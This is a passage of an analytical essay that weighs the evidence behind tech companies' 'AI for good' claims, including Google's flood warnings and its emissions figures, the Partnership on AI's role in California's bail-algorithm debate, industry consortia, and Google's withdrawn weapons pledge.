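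The economists Maulik Jagnani and Rohini Pande therefore tested whether volunteers could pass the warnings on. They ran a randomised trial with Google and a local relief charity, Yuganter, across twelve districts of Bihar. They chose village councils at random, and in some of these areas volunteers told households whenever Google's system triggered an alert (Jagnani and Pande, 2025, *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*).

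In early results reported by IDinsight, a research organisation, the researchers estimated that every dollar spent would save households $12 to $36 in medical costs in a season of severe flooding. Where flooding was worst, households in areas with volunteers were also less likely than the comparison group to draw on savings, mortgage assets, take out loans or cut back on essentials. Because the researchers assigned the areas at random, differences in villages' wealth or organisation are unlikely to explain the result.

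The savings would be smaller in a mild year. Google was also a partner in this trial of its own product, although independent academics designed and publicly registered it. It is hard to say how much of the benefit came from AI. The volunteers needed a forecast to pass on, but an ordinary government forecast might have worked nearly as well. To find out, researchers would have to give Google's alerts to volunteers in some villages and the best alternative to volunteers in others. Without that comparison, the trial is good evidence for warning people through neighbours they know but weaker evidence for the value of the neural network.

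Other field evidence is thinner. The Indian Red Cross Society's *Improving Flood early warning alert system* describes more than 90 alerts in Bihar and 40 in Assam, all of which residents and volunteers confirmed as accurate. That is encouraging, but checking only the alerts people received leaves out floods for which no alert came. In Bangladesh, the charity GiveDirectly planned a 2026 trial covering over 100,000 families to test whether cash helps more if it arrives before a flood. The Xylom quotes GiveDirectly's humanitarian manager, Federico Barreras, as saying that the practice needs more scientific evidence.

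### Where "5 to 10%" came from

In November 2023, shortly before the COP28 climate summit in Dubai, Google said that AI could cut global greenhouse-gas emissions by 5 to 10%. Matias and Brandt (2023), in *Accelerating climate action with AI*, credited the figure to a new report with Boston Consulting Group, which described the report as "commissioned by and co-authored with Google".

The new report, *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023), took the number from a 2021 BCG article that it called a study. The article, *Reduce Carbon and Costs with the Power of AI*, advised companies on how to use AI to cut both. In it, Degot, Duranton and colleagues wrote that "in our experience with clients" AI can reduce emissions by 5 to 10%. They multiplied this by global emissions of about 53 billion tonnes a year to get 2.6 to 5.3 billion tonnes "if AI were applied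 to all emissions".

Their argument requires BCG's clients to be typical of everyone who emits greenhouse gases, including rice farmers, cattle herders and people with old boilers. Companies that hire consultants to cut emissions with AI are probably better able to do so than most emitters. The argument also requires that nobody spends the savings on producing more. If AI makes steel cheaper and customers buy more of it, the extra production cancels part of the cut in emissions.

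The two clients in the article did not reach 5% either. A steelmaker had cut emissions by 3%, and an oil and gas company by 1 to 1.5%. (The oil company's savings of 3,500 to 5,500 tonnes imply that it started from only about 350,000 tonnes a year, so BCG was probably describing one of the company's operations.) Cuts of 1 to 3% in all global emissions would come to roughly 0.5 to 1.6 billion tonnes. Degot and colleagues explained that the steelmaker had already become more efficient before it adopted AI, and they expected cuts of 5 to 10% from the industry as a whole. That is possible, but BCG, which made the forecast, sells the service.

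People presented the number with more authority as they repeated it. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) traced the claim back to its source and found that the 2023 report described experience with clients as a "study", and that Google's representatives later introduced the number with the words "research shows". The companies did keep qualifiers such as "could". Dannouni and colleagues also gave a lower estimate, from Microsoft and the consultancy PwC, of 4% from AI in four sectors, and conceded that nobody had a robust forecast of AI's future energy use.

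By April 2026, Google had better evidence to cite. Vahdat and colleagues rely on a 2025 paper by the economist Nicholas Stern and others, which estimates that AI in power, food and transport could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. (They cite it as a *Nature* paper, but it appeared in *npj Climate Action*, another journal from the same publisher.) Stern's team at least named the sectors and modelled how AI might speed up the adoption of cleaner technology. This is still an estimate of what could happen if people used AI this way, and Stern warned that leaving AI's uses to markets "could prove to be risky", according to LSE.

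### Google's emissions and the reductions it claims

Google's own emissions, meanwhile, rose by 18% in 2025, the largest annual increase the company has reported, and its electricity demand rose by 37%, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon* reported that Google's emissions had grown by 82% since 2019, although the company had committed to halving them by 2030. Google's purchases of clean energy held down the emissions from its operations, which fell by 2% in 2025, but emissions from its supply chain grew by a quarter.

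Google's chief sustainability officer wrote in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026) that nine Google products, including smart thermostats and a Google Maps feature that suggests fuel-saving routes, helped other people cut an estimated 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. She described this as roughly three times Google's own emissions.

The ratio depends on how one counts those emissions. Brandt writes in a footnote that she used the company's "ambition-based" measure, which excludes part of the supply chain and gives credit for some purchases that the standard rules don't yet recognise. Emissions on that measure are about 14 million tonnes. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* lists about 19 million tonnes under the standard rules, which makes the claimed reductions closer to twice Google's emissions. Without credit for the clean energy that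 Google buys, the total is about 31 million tonnes and the ratio falls to 1.3. The accountants found nothing in the emissions figures that needed a material correction, but they did not review the 41 million tonnes of claimed reductions.

A bigger problem with the 41 million tonnes is working out what would have happened without Google. Joshi's example is Solar API, a tool that uses aerial images to estimate how much sunlight a roof receives. In its previous environmental report, Google credited the tool with helping partners save 6 million tonnes in 2024, but a footnote shows that this was everything the solar panels saved. Suppose an installer uses the tool on 100 roofs, and 95 of the owners would have bought panels anyway. Google's method would credit the tool with helping all 100, although it deserves credit only for five roofs, plus whatever it added by improving the layout of the others.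 The 6 million tonnes made up nearly a quarter of the 26 million that Google claimed for its products that year. The total rose to 41 million partly because Google counted nine products in 2025, up from five in 2024.

Google tested its work on contrails more rigorously, using a control group, which the estimate for solar panels lacks. Contrails are thin clouds left by planes, and they cause about 35% of aviation's warming effect. Google worked with American Airlines to predict where they would form. In a trial of 2,400 transatlantic flights, those that successfully followed a route designed to avoid contrails formed them 62% less often than the control group, according to Vahdat and colleagues. The figure may overstate the method's benefit, because it excludes flights that were offered such a route but did not fly it, and these may have faced harder conditions.

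### The 2026 audit of climate claims

Joshi, an energy analyst working for a group of environmental campaigns, later audited the industry's claims more widely. He took eight prominent reports, papers and web pages, including documents from Google, Microsoft and the International Energy Agency, and extracted 154 claims that some use of AI reduces emissions. He recorded the kind of AI each claim involved and the evidence cited for it. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, while 29% cited corporate publications and 36% cited nothing.

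Only four of the 154 claims concerned general-purpose chatbots and similar generative tools, and all four came from one Microsoft document. The rest concerned "traditional" AI, such as weather prediction and image recognition. Joshi also counted chatbots with narrow uses as traditional AI. He argued that companies were using the benefits of one technology to excuse the energy use of another. The computer scientist David Rolnick, who co-founded the non-profit Climate Change AI, had made the same complaint, writing that it was possible to have AI that helps the climate without AI that uses a lot of energy.

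Google's flood model supports their point. Its researchers trained it in about ten hours on a single graphics processor, so forecasting floods doesn't require a new data centre. But Google's flood work isn't completely separate from large generative models. The company used its own, Gemini, to turn news reports into records of past floods for the urban flash-flood forecasts it added in 2026.

Joshi went too far when he concluded that a net benefit from AI was "utterly implausible". He counted claims rather than tonnes of emissions avoided, so a few well-supported uses could account for most of the reductions. He also left out the modelling behind the largest estimates, including Stern's, and considered only the written claims around it. His audit shows that companies often provide poor evidence for these benefits, but the benefits may still exist, and Joshi accepts that some examples came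 with real measurements.

### How Google uses these projects in the risk debate

Google has aimed its climate claim at policymakers more directly than any other part of its AI-for-good work. Dannouni and colleagues wrote for policymakers, asking governments to encourage data sharing, make the technology affordable and promote its responsible use. In December 2023, Google's sustainability chief and BCG's chair published an opinion article in Fortune (Brandt and Lesser, 2023). BCG's summary of the article, *AI Could Be Humanity's Last Chance to Meet Climate Goals* (2023), calls for "smart policy decisions" to enable AI. According to Joshi, Google was still using the 5 to 10% figure in April 2025, in a policy roadmap for the European Union.

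People who argue that restricting AI does harm by postponing its benefits can use a number like this, but it supports their case only against rules that would slow the uses that produce the savings. If AI could save at least 2.6 billion tonnes of emissions a year, a law that delayed those uses for a year would seem very harmful. But a law on facial recognition or on tests for the most powerful models would not delay a steelmaker's control system.

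The claim does address one specific risk, the damage that data centres do to the climate. Vahdat and colleagues discuss AI's environmental harms and benefits in the same paper, and write of its potential to "offset the environmental costs associated with AI". They also acknowledge that AI won't automatically do more good than harm and that "success is not guaranteed". This is the right kind of answer, because the benefit and the harm can both be measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide. It would succeed if Google could show that the savings were real, that they would not have happened anyway and that they depended on the new data centres.

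The flood forecasts and most of the grants don't address any particular risk from AI, though Google can mention them when someone raises concerns about surveillance, bias or loss of control.

### What counts as "good"?

In 2021, Josh Cowls, Luciano Floridi and colleagues at Oxford proposed a definition of AI for social good and collected a database of 108 projects, sorted by the UN development goals they served. Under their definition, a project has to help with a problem that harms people or nature, or support a development that society has reason to prefer, without creating new harms or worsening inequality. This is stricter than a company's usual practice of choosing a worthy subject, but it is hard to apply because somebody has to decide which harms count. Counting projects also gives a pilot study with 50 users the same weight as a service with millions.

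Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, objected in 2019 that computer scientists relied on a vague, common-sense notion of "good". He argued that this hid political disagreements and that a real improvement could make things worse in the long run. A more accurate risk score for criminal defendants, for example, might make it easier to keep jailing people before trial when the better reform would be to jail fewer of them. Green's objection applies less to flood warnings, which almost everyone wants, than to a grant to automate public services, where people disagree about what the service should do.

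João Magalhães and Nick Couldry, who study media and data, argued in 2021 that big technology companies use such projects to gather more data and to decide for themselves what the social good is. Google's selection process gives this some support. The charities proposed the projects, but Google chose among them, and only proposals that used AI could win.

The best reply is that the help is real and that people often had no alternative. A family in Bihar that avoids a loan after a flood is better off whether or not Google has a sound theory of what is good, and two billion people had no other company offering them free forecasts for ungauged rivers. Critics who want governments to provide this service instead may be right about the ideal arrangement, but governments had decades to do so.

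Dependence on Google is a more practical worry, and it varies between projects. Google has published a research version of its flood model along with trained copies, so another agency could run one if it obtained the weather data. A charity that has built its service on Google Cloud with free credit is more dependent. When the credit runs out, it has to pay Google, find another donor or rebuild the service elsewhere.

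## What have industry consortia done in the name of AI's benefits?

Sceptics can dismiss Google's AI-for-good projects as advertising because Google chooses them itself. A claim of benefit is harder to dismiss when rival companies make it together with universities and civil-liberties groups. On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society, now usually called the Partnership on AI. The consortium later came to include universities and civil-liberties groups.

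The founders of the Partnership on AI wrote that AI had "tremendous potential" to improve health care, education, manufacturing and transport, and that they hoped to maximise it, according to TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). They promised to recommend best practices in areas such as fairness, transparency and reliability, and to publish their research under an open licence, and said the organisation did not intend to lobby governments. The Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions* later listed four goals, including better public understanding of AI's "potential benefits, and costs" and support for "socially benevolent applications". The same staff therefore had to promote AI's good uses and scrutinise its bad ones.

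### Who pays for the Partnership and who runs it

The founding companies pledged an undisclosed sum over several years, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Companies that join now contribute annually. Foundations also give money, including $550,000 from the Ford Foundation between 2023 and 2025. Partnership on AI's *Form 990* (2026), its US tax return for 2024, lists revenue of $9.0 million, of which $8.4 million came from contributions. That is a little over a third of what Google gave away in its first AI-for-good grant competition.

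Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes rules meant to keep the companies from controlling the work. Companies can't tie their main funding to a particular project. The board must have as many directors from non-profit organisations as from companies. Fortune (2016) reported plans for a board of ten, but after Apple joined, the board had six company seats and six others. Directors approve the overall research strategy but have no say over the findings of individual projects.

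These rules make it hard for a company to pay for a particular conclusion. They protect less against the influence a company has because it could stop paying. Staff who know that these companies fund their salaries may drop an awkward subject before any director objects. Outsiders wouldn't know whether this happens unless they could see which projects staff had proposed and abandoned.

The Partnership had over 80 members in 2019 and more than 150 by July 2026, with companies a minority, at least by number. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Future of Life Institute among the partners, but not Anthropic or Nvidia. It also omits Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all of which VentureBeat (2020) named as members. These three groups may have left for ordinary reasons such as lack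 of staff time, but their absence weakens the Partnership's claim to bring companies together with their critics.

### The dispute over California's bail law

The best-documented case of the Partnership trying to influence a law began in August 2018, when California's governor signed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10). The bill would have abolished cash bail, the money that defendants put up to get out of jail before trial. Defendants who can't afford it often stay in jail without having been convicted.

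Under SB 10, officials would instead use a risk assessment tool, a statistical program similar to COMPAS, to estimate how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or commit a new crime. They would release most low-risk defendants and hold high-risk ones, who could argue for release before a judge. Local court rules would determine what happened to medium-risk defendants. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 25, Replace Cash Bail with Risk Assessments Referendum (2020)* explains that the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, would choose the approved tools.

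Human Rights Watch (2018) opposed the law because it gave judges too much discretion and relied on profiles to help decide who stayed in jail. It complained that the Council's first proposed rules did little about either problem.

In November 2018, Partnership staff asked academic members to contribute to a collective statement to the Council. "We believe there is room to impact this legislation," they wrote, according to The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*. Its writer, Rodrigo Ochigame, was then a graduate student researcher at the MIT Media Lab, which was a member of the Partnership. In December, he and three colleagues objected to the draft. One of them wrote that it would "validate the use" of risk assessment by presenting the issue as a technical problem that better data could solve.

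They had two reasons for opposing the tools. One was that arrest data reflect where police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime, but the police patrol the first more heavily and catch four in ten offenders there, compared with two in ten in the second. Arrest rates will be 4% and 2%, and a program trained on the arrest records will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. If courts then detain more people from that neighbourhood, their longer records may raise the scores of similar people in future.

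Their other reason would remain even if the data were perfect. A score describes how often people with similar characteristics have reoffended or missed court in the past. Many civil-rights groups think that a court must not jail someone for resembling other people, and that a judge must hear evidence about the individual.

Ochigame and a colleague urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to leave the Partnership, and the colleague suggested giving the money spent on it to groups already working on criminal justice. Ito kept the lab in but complained privately to a hedge-fund executive that the Partnership watered down "stuff we try to say" against such algorithms. The Partnership still listed the Media Lab as a member in 2025.

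### What the Partnership actually recommended

The Partnership's report, published in April 2019, was much more critical of the tools than Ochigame's article suggests. He quotes its list of topics, such as data bias, user training and record-keeping, which makes it sound like a manual for using the tools properly, but he leaves out its main recommendation. Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019) advised policymakers either to avoid the tools altogether in decisions to incarcerate or to find ways to meet ten requirements first.

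Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* listed ten requirements for these tools and said that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten. Meeting the first, that the training data measure what they are supposed to measure, would take a major new data collection effort. Another would stop governments from using any tool whose maker kept its workings secret. The report said courts might reasonably use scores to release more people automatically, but it opposed using them to detain anyone without a prompt individual hearing.

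The report also described the line between "medium" and "high" risk as a choice for policymakers and the public, rather than a purely technical question. If a tool estimates that 300 of 1,000 defendants have at least a 30% chance of reoffending and 100 have at least a 50% chance, a court that sets the limit for detention at 30% will detain three times as many people as one that sets it at 50%, using the same tool with the same accuracy. It also warned against comparing the tools only with cash bail. According to the introduction, most participants in the Partnership on AI's discussions preferred to ask whether the tools were better than other possible reforms.

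The report took no side, though, on whether a much better tool could ever justify detention without a hearing. Members disagreed, so the staff reported the disagreement. The report did record that many experts think nobody can justly be detained on a score alone, which Ochigame called a "meek concession" made in response to criticism of the draft. A body with members as different as IBM and the ACLU will often have to report disagreements rather than settle them. It can say firmly that today's tools are bad, because its members agree on that, but it has trouble saying that a technology is wrong in principle.

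Some evidence supports Ochigame's fear that the report would help to legitimise the tools. Four days after it came out, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that had long studied and promoted pretrial risk assessment, welcomed the report and agreed with its principles in a *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). A supporter of the tools could read the ten requirements as a list of improvements to make. But Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights technology group that had criticised SB 10's rules, also praised the report and said that, to his group's knowledge, no US jurisdiction was close to meeting the requirements.

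Ochigame is a valuable witness because he was there and quotes emails that the public would otherwise not have seen. But he had volunteered for one of the groups campaigning against jail expansion. His colleagues' harshest comments were about a draft, and the published report is better evidence of what the Partnership told policymakers. The report doesn't support the charge that the Partnership simply endorsed the algorithms, though the staff may have strengthened it because people like Ochigame complained.

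The episode undermines the Partnership's claim to stay out of lobbying. Ochigame concedes that its work may not have met the legal definition of lobbying. Still, its staff tried to affect how a state carried out a particular law, which most people would call trying to influence policy. VentureBeat also reported that the Partnership had urged governments to create special visas for AI researchers. Such visas would help universities as well as the large companies that compete to hire these researchers.

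### Did the statement affect the law?

The Partnership on AI's report almost certainly did not cause the hold on SB 10. The bail industry filed a referendum against the law the day after the governor signed it, months before the Partnership asked anyone for a statement. By January 2019 the industry had enough signatures to put the law on hold, and the report did not come out until that April.

In November 2020, 56.4% of voters rejected SB 10, which appeared on the ballot as Proposition 25. The bail industry spent $10 million against it, while its supporters raised $13.6 million, according to JURIST's *California rejects proposition to end cash bail* (2020). Bail companies opposed it to stay in business, while many progressive groups wanted to end cash bail but feared that the new system would jail more people, as KQED reported. Some opponents also argued that the algorithm was biased, and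 the Partnership's report would have supported that argument. But civil-rights groups had been making it since 2018, and voters had probably heard it from them.

The algorithms still spread in California. When PPIC, a research institute in the state, published an overview, 49 of the 58 counties already used risk tools alongside bail. All 58 county courts now use them, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026). The state spends $70 million a year on the wider programme, which also pays for monitoring defendants and reminding them of court dates. The tools inform judges, who make the decision. This is closer to the Partnership's view than automatic detention would have been, but the Partnership had also asked courts to deal with the tools' problems before using them further.

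According to the Judicial Council of California, a separate 2019 law, SB 36, requires agencies that use the tools to validate them and publish information about them. Two of the Partnership's ten requirements were similar, but legislators may not have taken the idea from the Partnership, since other critics wanted the same things. A bill analysis or amendment that cited the report would be better evidence of the Partnership's influence.

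### Access Now and the "fig leaf"

As Ochigame pointed out, none of the Partnership's large founders sold pretrial risk tools, so criticising those tools did not hurt their business. But Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known vendors of facial recognition. The Partnership produced an educational resource on facial recognition and took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

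That silence was one reason Access Now, an international digital-rights organisation, resigned on 13 October 2020 after about a year as a member. It wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and had concluded that the Partnership would never support one. In its resignation letter, Access Now also wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the organisation. It had joined hoping to change what companies did, but "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies".

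Part of this dispute was predictable. When Access Now joined the Partnership, it had already written that ethical principles were only a first step and that governments needed to add binding safeguards. A consortium that includes vendors of facial recognition was also unlikely to call for a ban on it. The complaint about company conduct is more serious, because the Partnership itself said it was trying to change that conduct.

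Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that it chose its positions case by case, according to where it could have the most effect. She said that changing industry practice took time and that the organisation had run programmes for only two years. As evidence of progress, she mentioned that Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a competition to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI. Joining a competition is a small change. She also believed that work on fairness and transparency had influenced how companies dealt with those problems internally, but she declined to name the companies, so outsiders can't check this.

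Lyons had answered the broader charge of ethics washing a year earlier, in a 2019 interview with VentureBeat. She agreed that there was "definitely the risk" of people seeing such an organisation as a fig leaf for industry, but asked critics to judge the Partnership by its work. She said that companies could not veto work that made them look bad, and that AI researchers had created the Partnership, not the companies' communications departments.

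The origins Lyons described are real, as Suleyman's and Horvitz's work on the Puerto Rico conference shows. But sincere founders can still give their employers good publicity, and the absence of a veto matters most when a report would hurt a member's sales. The bail report did not test this. Facial recognition could have tested it, but the Partnership stayed neutral on that issue. Two cases are too few to rule out Lyons's explanation that the Partnership was choosing where it could be useful. Lyons said in 2020 that the Partnership had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in large technology companies, although it had started a project on sharing AI's economic gains.

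In 2020, three of the Partnership's members changed their conduct on facial recognition. IBM withdrew from the business, and Amazon and Microsoft temporarily stopped selling the technology to police. All three acted during the George Floyd protests, while the Partnership was taking no position. Public anger is a much more likely cause than anything the Partnership did.

### Ten years of guidance

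Since then, the Partnership has produced guidance on how developers should document their systems, how media companies should handle synthetic images and how to govern AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Newsrooms and small companies that can't afford their own ethics staff may find this guidance useful even if Amazon ignores it.

There is less evidence that members follow Partnership on AI's guidance. In June 2022, company directors on its board compared how their companies ran ethics teams. *Supporting Corporate Responsibilities with Emerging AI Technologies*, the consortium's summary, reports that an unnamed company described a review process that could stop a product. The summary also acknowledges possible gaps between endorsing AI ethics and fully practicing it. Even a review process that works well isn't evidence of the consortium's influence if the company would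 have set it up anyway.

The Partnership's present chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, made a similar point about the whole field in July 2026. "The responsible AI field does not lack principles," she said. "What it lacks is proof." Partnership on AI (2026) announced an online record, due to open to the public in spring 2027, where organisations will document what they have done, and an annual report assessing the results. This is a sensible response, although it comes ten years after the Partnership was founded. Its value will depend on whether anyone checks the entries, since companies have good reason to submit their successes and leave out products they should have stopped.

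### The Frontier Model Forum, the AI Alliance and AI for Good

A later consortium, the Frontier Model Forum, admits only companies that build the most advanced models, so charities cannot be members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, five days after promising the White House that they would set up or join a group to develop safety standards. Amazon and Meta joined the following year.

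The Forum concentrates on severe risks, such as models that help people make biological weapons. In its founding statement, it also promised to support uses of AI against climate change and cancer. Its members and several philanthropists committed more than $10 million to a fund for independent safety research. The donors included Jaan Tallinn, who had criticised IBM's letter to Congress six years earlier. The sum is small for companies of this size, but outside researchers had little other funding for such work.

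In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. This goes beyond publishing advice, because it commits companies to something they might otherwise avoid for competitive reasons. To judge how much the agreement has achieved, outsiders would need to know what the companies have shared and whether any of them changed or delayed a model as a result.

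IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies. It promotes open AI, which often means models that anyone can download and modify. Its members argue that openness spreads the benefits more widely and lets more people look for faults. In 2024 the alliance publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing for the largest models, which the governor later vetoed.

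Many academics in the Alliance support open models for reasons unrelated to IBM's or Meta's profits. But membership does not oblige a company to keep its models open. In July 2025, despite Meta's earlier enthusiasm for open models, Mark Zuckerberg cited new safety risks and wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He may have been right about the risks.

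The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, runs the AI for Good summit, which has promoted AI as a way to meet the UN's development goals since 2017. The summit accepts sponsorship from technology companies, which gain an association with the UN that they could not get from advertising.

In July 2025 the summit invited Abeba Birhane, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin who studies harms from AI, to give a keynote criticising the idea of "AI for social good". Birhane wrote afterwards that, shortly before the talk, organisers told her to cancel unless she removed references to Israel and Palestine, replaced "genocide" with "war crimes", and cut material that named large technology companies. She gave the shortened talk and published her original slides.

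A UN agency has diplomatic reasons to avoid a dispute over Gaza, whoever its sponsors are, but those reasons explain the cuts to material about companies less well. The organisers may have feared a legal complaint or wanted to protect sponsors, and we can't tell which from Birhane's account. Either way, the audience at an event about AI's benefits heard less about particular companies' conduct.

These gatherings have moved closer to official policymaking. The UN planned its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers, to take place alongside the 2026 summit in Geneva. The Partnership's founders had said ten years earlier that they did not intend to lobby, but its chief executive, Finlay, was a co-leader of the Dialogue's session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. That role involved helping to run a discussion among governments about how to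 regulate products made by the Partnership's members.

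## Have companies kept the AI principles they published?

Rebecca Finlay's complaint that the field has principles but lacks proof could apply to the companies' own lists of principles. If a company drops a promise once it becomes expensive, that is evidence of ethics washing, while a promise that limits what the company does is evidence against it.

A kept promise is stronger evidence of a company's sincerity the more it costs to keep. Almost any company will keep a promise that costs nothing, so outsiders learn little when one does. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that seven in ten sincere companies would give up a large contract to keep a promise, but only one in ten insincere companies would. Giving up the contract would then be fairly good evidence of sincerity, and better evidence than publishing a long list of principles.

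### What 24 companies did after publishing principles

In *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, a broad early check, de Laat (2021) searched the web for what 24 companies had done about their AI principles. He started from existing inventories of principles and kept only companies that build their own AI. Nineteen had published their own principles. He added five more, including Amazon, Apple and Facebook, because they had joined the Partnership on AI, whose members undertake to uphold its tenets. He left out Chinese companies and OpenAI, which had only recently begun selling products. Nearly all the companies promised most of the same five things: fairness, transparency, security, privacy and accountability.

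De Laat counted several kinds of activity as implementation: ethics committees and advisory councils, staff training, software tools that serve one of the principles, and money for outside research. Fourteen of the 24 companies reported no concrete steps in governing AI, and half had produced neither training materials nor tools. Seven, including Apple, Samsung and Sony, had published nothing on the subject.

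Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead of other companies in acting on their principles. Google's What-If Tool, for example, lets a developer change one loan applicant's details and see whether the model's prediction changes. IBM released software for about ten methods of reducing bias. The companies gave much of their software away. Google employees also proposed "model cards", which record what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people, and a team mainly from Microsoft proposed similar records for the data that models learn from.

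De Laat concluded that the charge of "mere" ethics washing does not apply to these three. By this he meant ethical theatre that produces nothing of value and is meant to keep regulation away. He is right on that definition, because the tools are useful. But a company can publish an excellent tool for measuring bias and still sell a biased model. To rule out ethics washing, we would also need to know whether the principles ever stopped or changed a product. De Laat asked this question and wrote that he could not answer it.

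A web search was unlikely to show whether companies had kept their principles, because it finds only what they choose to publish (in this case, in English). It counts a committee whether or not anyone listens to it, and misses a product that managers quietly cancelled. It also tends to favor companies with large publicity departments. The search does support the more limited conclusion that many companies which had signed up to principles could not point to anything they had done about them, even though they had good reason to publicize any action.

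De Laat also reported that ten of the companies had publicly accepted that AI needs government regulation as well as self-regulation. Nine would be more accurate, because the German software company SAP had argued in 2018 that AI needed no new law, and joined the European Union's discussions after the European Commission pressed ahead anyway. Most of the others, including IBM, wanted rules for particular high-risk uses. Microsoft changed its position in 2018 and Google in 2020, and de Laat attributes much of the change to public anger over facial recognition. However, supporting regulation in general commits a company to little until a government proposes a particular law.

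### Google's promise not to build weapons

Google's principles are a better test than most because they included a promise that could cost the company money. In June 2018 Google called them "concrete standards" that would govern its research and affect its business decisions. It ruled out weapons, some kinds of surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

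Google's weapons clause covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage might fall outside the clause, even if an officer later uses the footage to choose a target. Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

Still, the principles seem to have had some effect. That October, Google dropped out of the bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI contract, worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But Google also said it lacked some of the government certifications the work required, so it may not have been able to win the contract anyway.

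In March 2019 Google announced a council of outsiders to advise it on hard cases. Google hoped the council would help it avoid press scandals, employee protests and legal trouble, according to MIT Technology Review (2019). Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named eight members, who were to meet four times that year. They included the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,300 Google employees signed a petition against James, Biometric Update reported. Nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council, saying it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

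This episode is weak evidence of ethics washing, although critics called it that. Google gave in to petitioners who objected to one member, James. According to a 2019 defence of the council on the website of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Google had wanted forceful critics to "stress test" its policy. A company that wanted a council only for show would be unlikely to want that. Google's later conduct is stronger evidence. It could have replaced James and kept the other members, but instead it promised to find different ways of getting outside opinions. Two years later, de Laat found no standing advisory council of outsiders at Google's parent company, Microsoft or IBM.

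On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue. *Responsible AI*, a blog post by Demis Hassabis and the senior vice president James Manyika, gives the company's reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. Hassabis and Manyika also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They believed democracies should win it by having companies and governments work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

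Google's post does not mention the weapons pledge. In a letter published by his office, Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained about the omission. When a news agency asked Google about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the same post, according to Fortune (2025).

In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It also says that it will assess whether the benefits of its work substantially outweigh the risks. It made a similar promise in 2018, but it also ruled some things out then. Outsiders can use a leaked contract to show that a company broke a promise not to build weapons, but if the company promised to build them only when the benefits outweigh the risks, it can say that it did the weighing.

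Google's argument about national security is a reason to drop its promise about weapons. Democratic governments will use AI in their armed forces, and they may be safer buying it from a company with good safety researchers than from one without. But the argument doesn't explain why Google also dropped its promise about surveillance, which ruled out only surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

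The privacy group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). It is fairer to call the promise withdrawn, since Google had said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned. But a promise gives people very little to rely on if the company can withdraw it at any time without saying so.

Sam Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026) reports that Google signed a contract for classified military work in April 2026. The next month, the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The Chinese outlet Guancha, summarising a BBC investigation, reported that the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic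 mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control. How strict these limits are depends largely on who decides what is appropriate. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind that October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses and little knowledge of them. Google replied that it reviews all such contracts against its AI principles.

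Another researcher who left, Alex Turner, had tried to stop the deal from inside the company. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". That may be true of the 2025 version, but the principles have changed since 2018.

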